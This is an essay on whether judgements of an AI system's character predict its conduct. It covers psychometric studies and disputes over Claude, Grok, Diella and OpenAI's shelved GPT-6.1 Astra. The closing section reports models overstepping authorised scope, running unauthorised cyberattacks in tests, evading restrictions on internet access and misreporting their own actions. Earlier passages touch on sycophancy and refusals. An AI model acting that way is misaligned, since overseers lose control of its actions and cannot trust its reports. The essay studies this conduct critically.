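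| Behaviour | Questions about that behaviour | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as similar questions do with people, but none of the Big Five figures was distinguishable from zero. So part of the earlier failure came from asking the wrong questions. Nadia would learn more by asking her assistant what it would do about an unauthorised refund than by asking whether it is conscientious.

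However, when a model writes that it will be careful and then starts the task in the same conversation, that statement can influence how it does the task. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore moved the task to a separate conversation. The link between what the model said and what it did collapsed for sycophancy but held for honesty and for a test of social bias. They attribute this to honesty and social bias depending less on what is in the conversation. Nadia's assistant answers each tenant in a new conversation, so the intentions it states in Monday's chat may have no influence on Tuesday's email.

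Within a conversation, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on the bias test (−0.59). The researchers had expected this kind of result, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Someone who knows about the reversal in advance can still use the stated intention to predict behavior, but a user who took it at face value would guess wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the links for honesty and sycophancy were also reversed.

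Kocielnik and colleagues found that social bias carried over almost perfectly from one conversation to the next, honesty carried over partly, and sycophancy did not carry over at all. No questionnaire can predict a tendency that doesn't carry over, and watching the system closely for a month may not help much either.

### What observers see that models don't report

All of these correlations compare versions of a single model, but a person choosing an assistant needs to know how different models compare. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, studied differences between models and replaced the human questionnaires with his own 300 items. The items covered things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and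 the answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three other language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the model judges' ratings, but only 0.09 with the tested models' self-reports, which would account for less than 1% of the variation. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

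Human raters were most consistent about guardedness, but their ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the models' reports of their own guardedness (−0.14). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reported being far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The failure of self-reports doesn't show that users' impressions fail as well. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warned that a chatbot's reported personality may not match the one people perceive in it. Nadia judged her assistant by reading its drafts, much as Contreras's raters judged models by reading their replies. The raters' agreement with the model judges suggests that models differ in ways an observer can detect. But the raters judged replies that were in front of them, and agreement that those replies are cautious doesn't show that anyone can correctly predict what the same model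 will do with access to a mailbox.

### Reading a personality from a chatbot's writing

Psychologists at the University of Mainz, led by Sophie Körner, studied how people judge chatbots from the chatbots' self-descriptions. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), 70 people and seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. They also wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten people and six language models then read the descriptions, rated the writers' traits, and guessed which writers were human.

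The chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people described themselves. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* reports that readers also rated the chatbots' texts more favourably than the human texts on all five traits, with the largest difference for emotional stability.

The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the researchers retested one chatbot a day later and found a correlation of 0.88 between its two sets of Big Five scores. That is about as stable as people's scores usually are, but the result covers only one chatbot over one day. Contreras's questionnaire was also highly consistent, yet its scores barely predicted how people would rate the models' behaviour.

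Human judges did better than chance on six of the seven traits, including openness and conscientiousness, but not on narcissism. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the writers' questionnaire scores, against 0.33 for the language models that acted as judges. The two press accounts differ on whose traits were judged. Nautilus describes people identifying traits in AI-written texts, while Asharq Al-Awsat says they judged human writers. If the figure covers only human writers, it doesn't measure how well people read chatbots. Either way, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the scores.

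Even if the judges could have told from a paragraph exactly how a chatbot would score on a questionnaire, they would only have matched one self-description with another. A job applicant who calls himself punctual in a cover letter will probably say the same on a form, but an employer has to see when he arrives to find out whether he is. Körner and colleagues studied how personality appears in language. They did not give the chatbots any tasks to carry out, so their experiment did not test whether perceived personality predicts behavior.

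People can also recognise a character that a model is only playing. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and Cao (2023) assigned personalities to language models and had them write stories. Readers identified some of the assigned traits with up to 80% accuracy, though they did much worse when they knew the author was an AI system. People can recognise such a trait in a story without learning whether the model will show it in other tasks.

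### How steady the impression is

A user's impression may also hold only under the conditions in which she formed it. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes an experiment in which five chatbots answered a 60-item personality questionnaire 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin. Their answers were generally stable within each language but shifted between the two. Some shifts were too small for a user to notice. ChatGPT-4o, for instance, averaged 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin.

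Those results also came from questionnaires, but Anthropic has found in real conversations too that Claude behaves differently depending on the language and the model version. Anthropic doesn't yet know whether this is a fault or an adaptation to local norms. If one of Nadia's tenants writes in Polish, she should be slower to assume that the assistant will behave as it does when it drafts in English.

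Personas may also be getting harder to characterize. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested this in an April 2026 LessWrong post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*. Older chat models struck the writer as templated and generic. Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 vary their style more and change direction suddenly, and their personalities also seem less coherent to the writer, even as the models become more capable.

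This is one observer's impression, as the title makes clear, not a measurement. It also doesn't settle how a model will act. A model that varies its style may still refuse every unauthorised refund. But if the looseness extends to its conduct, long experience with an older assistant would be poor preparation for using its replacement. Han and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes its questionnaire answers steadier. They compared models before and after that training, not older assistants with newer ones, so their result doesn't contradict nostalgebraist's impression.

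### Testing character against a track record

A decisive test would have to begin before deployment. People like the eventual users would talk to each system, rate its personality, and predict what it would do in particular situations. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only the system's results on earlier tasks. Researchers would then give every system unfamiliar tasks and compare both sets of predictions with what it did. The second group is essential because a system rated cautious may simply have made few mistakes so far, in which case the rating would not improve on predictions made from its record.

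One standard way to score such forecasts is:

score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the system does the predicted thing and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose ten assistants each face a tenant who demands a free month's rent, and two of them grant it without authority. A forecaster who knows only that similar assistants made this mistake in 20% of earlier disputes gives each a 20% chance and scores 0.16. A second forecaster talks to all ten, judges two to be reckless, and gives those two a 60% chance and the others 10%. If she has picked the right two, she scores 0.04. If those two behave well and two she thought careful grant the free rent, she scores 0.24 and would have done better to ignore their personalities.

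The tasks have to be unfamiliar because, on familiar ones, a system's past results are probably hard to beat as a predictor. They also have to be real work. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that earlier tests of behaviour often used tasks that nobody had independently shown to measure the trait, or that differed little from a questionnaire. Giving an assistant a working mailbox and a deposit to refund would be a better test than asking it a multiple-choice question about refunds.

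Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest running the tasks in fresh conversations, so that a system can't act out what it has just told the raters. Each system should also face each situation several times, because variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Contreras's results support using human raters. The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a test that relied on AI judges could make self-descriptions look more accurate than users would find them.

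The systems should differ more in character than in ability. Otherwise, a rater who noticed only that some systems are more capable could appear to judge character well. The researchers would also need many systems. With 25, as in Contreras's study, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and a useful correlation could easily be weaker.

Nadia could try a rough version herself. She could switch off sending and give the assistant twenty invented messages of kinds it hasn't handled, such as a threat to sue or a request from a tenant's estranged husband for her new address. Before reading each draft, she would write down what she expected. If she were often wrong, she would know not to rely on her impression. If she were right every time, that would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an assistant that makes a serious mistake on one such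 message in fifty has about a 67% chance of getting through twenty without one.

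## How governments and developers have used judgements of character to grant or withhold authority

Nadia's decision affects only one mailbox, and she can reverse it tomorrow. Governments and developers decide what AI systems may do in armies, ministries and products with millions of users, and they too have argued about the systems' character. In 2026 a US defence official objected to what he called an AI model's "soul". A few months earlier, Albania's prime minister had promised to put an AI system in charge of public contracts, partly because he considered it incorruptible.

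| System and decision-maker | Authority at stake | Claims about its character | Other reasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US Defense Department | Military work, including uses its developer forbade | Its "constitution" and "soul" would bias its work | Contract terms, past refusals, a public quarrel | The department excluded it, and courts disagreed about whether it could |
| Grok, US Defense Department | Military work, later on classified systems | Erratic, after antisemitic posts | Its developer accepted the department's terms | It received a contract and access |
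| Diella, Albanian government | Awarding public contracts | Incorruptible and tireless | Corruption scandals, hopes of joining the EU | It has a minister's title but unclear powers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | Longer tasks with less supervision | Deceptive and apt to overstep instructions | Recent incidents with other models | OpenAI shelved its release |

Politics, contracts and performance differed along with the systems' apparent character, so none of these cases can isolate the effect of personality. They do show how people argue from a system's character when the stakes are high, and what evidence they have.

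### Claude and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department was using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers who could expose military systems to sabotage, and no American company had publicly received it before.

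The department's main argument was that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. According to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government also raised a practical worry in court, that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during an operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Because the department by then depended heavily on the model, it had good reason to want to know in advance when the model might stop working.

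Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because of reliability, so it was asking a customer to trust its product less than the customer wanted to. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. He opposed mass surveillance because AI can combine harmless-looking public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. According to The Republic, Anthropic also emphasised that the protections it wanted were narrow.

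Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, added arguments about character. Gairola (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that he needed a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". Semafor reports that he also said there that he didn't want the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model whose "policy bias" came from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people. He had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets.

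Michael went further in an interview with CNBC. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes his complaint about policy preferences "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". He said that these could "pollute" the supply chain and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. The word "soul" came from the "Soul overview", a version of Claude's constitution that a user had discovered before Anthropic published the full text in January.

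Without that word, Michael's claim is a prediction that a model trained to have certain values will do worse work on weapons, even on tasks that no contract forbids. The loss of accuracy after warmth training suggests this could be true. But the evidence on whether a trained character predicts behavior on new tasks is mixed, and in Gizmodo's account of the interview, Michael gave no example of poor work by Claude. The department could have tested his claim by giving several models the same design problems and asking engineers to judge the results without telling them which model produced each one.

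The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that Michael's objections applied either to every large language model or to none. Michael had also said that Claude was anxious and that Anthropic gave it a 20% chance of being sentient. Marcus pointed out that the estimate of 15% to 20% came from the model, not the company, and that Claude had only produced text about being anxious. Language models have also claimed to have children. Marcus agreed that it is dangerous to put error-prone models into weapons, but he did not think the danger was specific to Anthropic, since OpenAI's models have built-in guardrails too.

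Marcus is right about the anxiety, because a model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence even of how it will behave. His argument about guardrails is weaker, because two models with guardrails can still refuse different requests, and a buyer may reasonably prefer one of them. That preference would justify buying from another supplier, but it doesn't obviously justify a label designed for saboteurs.

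The military was still using Claude in operations in Iran while Michael was making these arguments. His interviewer asked why, if the danger was real, the department did not remove the model immediately. Michael answered that nobody could "rip out" such a deeply embedded system overnight, and that officials were watching it closely. Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says* describes an internal memo that allowed use beyond the planned six-month phase-out where Claude was critical and had no alternative.

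The department's continued use of Claude suggests that officials thought losing it at once would be worse than keeping it for some months. That is not enough to infer that the department secretly trusted Claude. People can use a system without trusting it, as the medical student did with a chatbot every day, and replacing a military system takes much longer than giving up a chatbot.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, had stronger evidence that the department's fears were not its real reason for the designation. She blocked it temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* gives her reasoning. Days before he called Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to supply its technology. The government had also kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.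 Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. She found Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model, though she accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September, when it upheld a second designation by two votes to one. This designation rested on another statute, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent, only that the department reasonably feared Claude might not cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting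 judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could supply updates.

The model's refusals give the department a better argument than Michael's remarks about a soul because they show how the model behaves, but they are a narrow sample. A refusal to answer researchers suggests that the model is more likely to refuse other requests. It doesn't show how often the model would refuse in combat, or that its work on body armour would be worse. The majority did not have to settle those questions, because it only had to decide whether the department's concern was reasonable.

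By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling. The first designation remained blocked but the second was in force, so the department could still require its contractors to remove Claude.

### Grok

The Defense Department was more accommodating towards Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, after an update to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts, apologised and blamed the update. On 14 July, the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. In early 2026 it reached an agreement with xAI to use Grok on classified systems.

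The posts evidently did not prevent the contract or the later access. But the announcement followed them so closely that officials had probably settled most of the contract already, and deciding not to cancel a contract is different from deciding to buy. Officials may also have thought that xAI had fixed the fault, or that a military version with its own instructions would behave differently from the public one. The order of events doesn't show which of these they believed, or whether they considered the posts at all.

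Any of these beliefs would have needed checking. If a change of instructions can make a chatbot praise Hitler, its good behaviour last month is weak evidence of how it will behave after the next change. A careful buyer would want to know who can change the instructions and who tests the system afterwards. The contract announcement alone doesn't show whether the department asked about either.

A company's answer to the contract term seems to explain the department's decisions better than its model's character does. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for an erratic system without conditions over a steadier one that might refuse. The Republic reports Michael's statement that Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to the terms that Anthropic resisted. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests and has its own Model Spec, yet the department did not label it a risk.

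With only four companies, politics could explain the pattern equally well. President Trump had called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs". Semafor reports that a leaked memo, in which Amodei called Trump a petty dictator, encouraged officials to carry out their threats. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, agrees that personalities affected the dispute, though he meant the negotiators' personalities rather than Claude's.

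### Diella

The Albanian government deliberately gave its AI system, Diella, a persona. Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents online. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. It appeared as a woman in traditional costume when it addressed parliament. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government had given no details of any human oversight.

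MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Rama's case for the appointment: "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests". This is true of any ordinary software and doesn't make a tender honest, because someone who wants a bribe may still write the criteria the software applies or choose the documents it processes. Rama attributed integrity to the system, but the integrity of the result depends largely on the people who run it.

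He also had reasons that would apply to a system without a face. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to reduce corruption. Procurement has been a source of scandals for years. If software applied the same published rules to every bidder, officials would have less room to favour their friends.

Diella has the title of minister, but its actual authority is less clear. MIR Online reports that Albania will not delegate procurement to it exclusively. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, describes the economy minister's aim of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. If she said this after Diella's appointment, as seems likely, AI was not yet part of the procurement process when Diella became minister for it.

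The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so he answers for the system as a whole. This doesn't settle which official would answer for a contract awarded to the wrong company. The persona could do some harm here because, if Vanneste and Puranam are right, a bidder who blames Diella may forget to ask who set its rules.

24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a cover for a plan to embezzle money. These are allegations, and they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they are a reason to find out who controls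 the software rather than rely on an honest-looking avatar.

Reporter quotes Albanian social media users who predicted at the start that in Albania even Diella would become corrupt. A few comments can't show what the public thought, but they suggest that people can enjoy or mock a persona without believing what a politician says about it.

In a November 2026 video, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes, and describes Diella's role as overseeing and administering procedures. Rama also promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand. If he keeps that promise, bidders will have a much better reason for trust than Diella's lack of personal interests, because they won't need to form an opinion of Diella.

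### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had test results to inform its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

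Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. A tester can count each of these failures by comparing what the model did with what it was allowed to do, and the model's account of its actions with the record of them.

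Journalists soon turned the counts back into descriptions of personality. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, also reports in the headline that the model cheated and opened apps without permission. OpenAI uses similar language, including deceptive behaviour and "model laziness". Such words are convenient labels for a measured tendency, but they mislead readers who expect the model to have the rest of the human trait. Someone who lies about his work may well lie about his expenses, but a model that misreports its actions in long tasks may still answer history questions correctly.

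The laziness matters because OpenAI had reduced it. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that developers have to balance this persistence against staying within limits. A user who tried the model for an afternoon might have admired its diligence, but the same persistence could have led it to continue despite an instruction to stop, on an occasion the user never saw.

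Suppose Nadia's present assistant finishes 80 of every 100 requests and oversteps its instructions in one, while a more persistent version finishes 90 but oversteps in three. If each finished request saves her 5 minutes, the new version saves an extra 50 minutes per 100 requests, so it is worth having only if she loses less than 25 minutes to each of the two extra oversteps. If she loses 120 minutes to each, as in the earlier example of an error she fails to catch, she loses four hours in total. She should then keep the less persistent assistant, even though the new one would seem more capable on most days.

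Test results are public only for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 made no such attack in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside its scope, then justified going ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

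The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The rates therefore don't predict how often a customer would see such behaviour. But they allow a comparison between models under similar conditions, which an impression that one model is more reckless than another can't provide.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same month, so a bad test result alone doesn't determine what a developer will permit. Developers also have to decide how much overstepping is acceptable and judge how far safeguards can contain it. Mint and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* give no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether OpenAI had changed its standard.

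Other incidents at OpenAI may have affected that standard. On 20 September, during training, another OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and the company paused much of the work on its most capable models. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Without these incidents, even a developer with good measurements might have been more willing to release the same model.

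Nadia can make a small version of the comparison behind OpenAI's tests, though she can't repeat the tests themselves. Each Friday she could ask her assistant which messages it has sent and what it promised in them, then check its answers against the sent folder.
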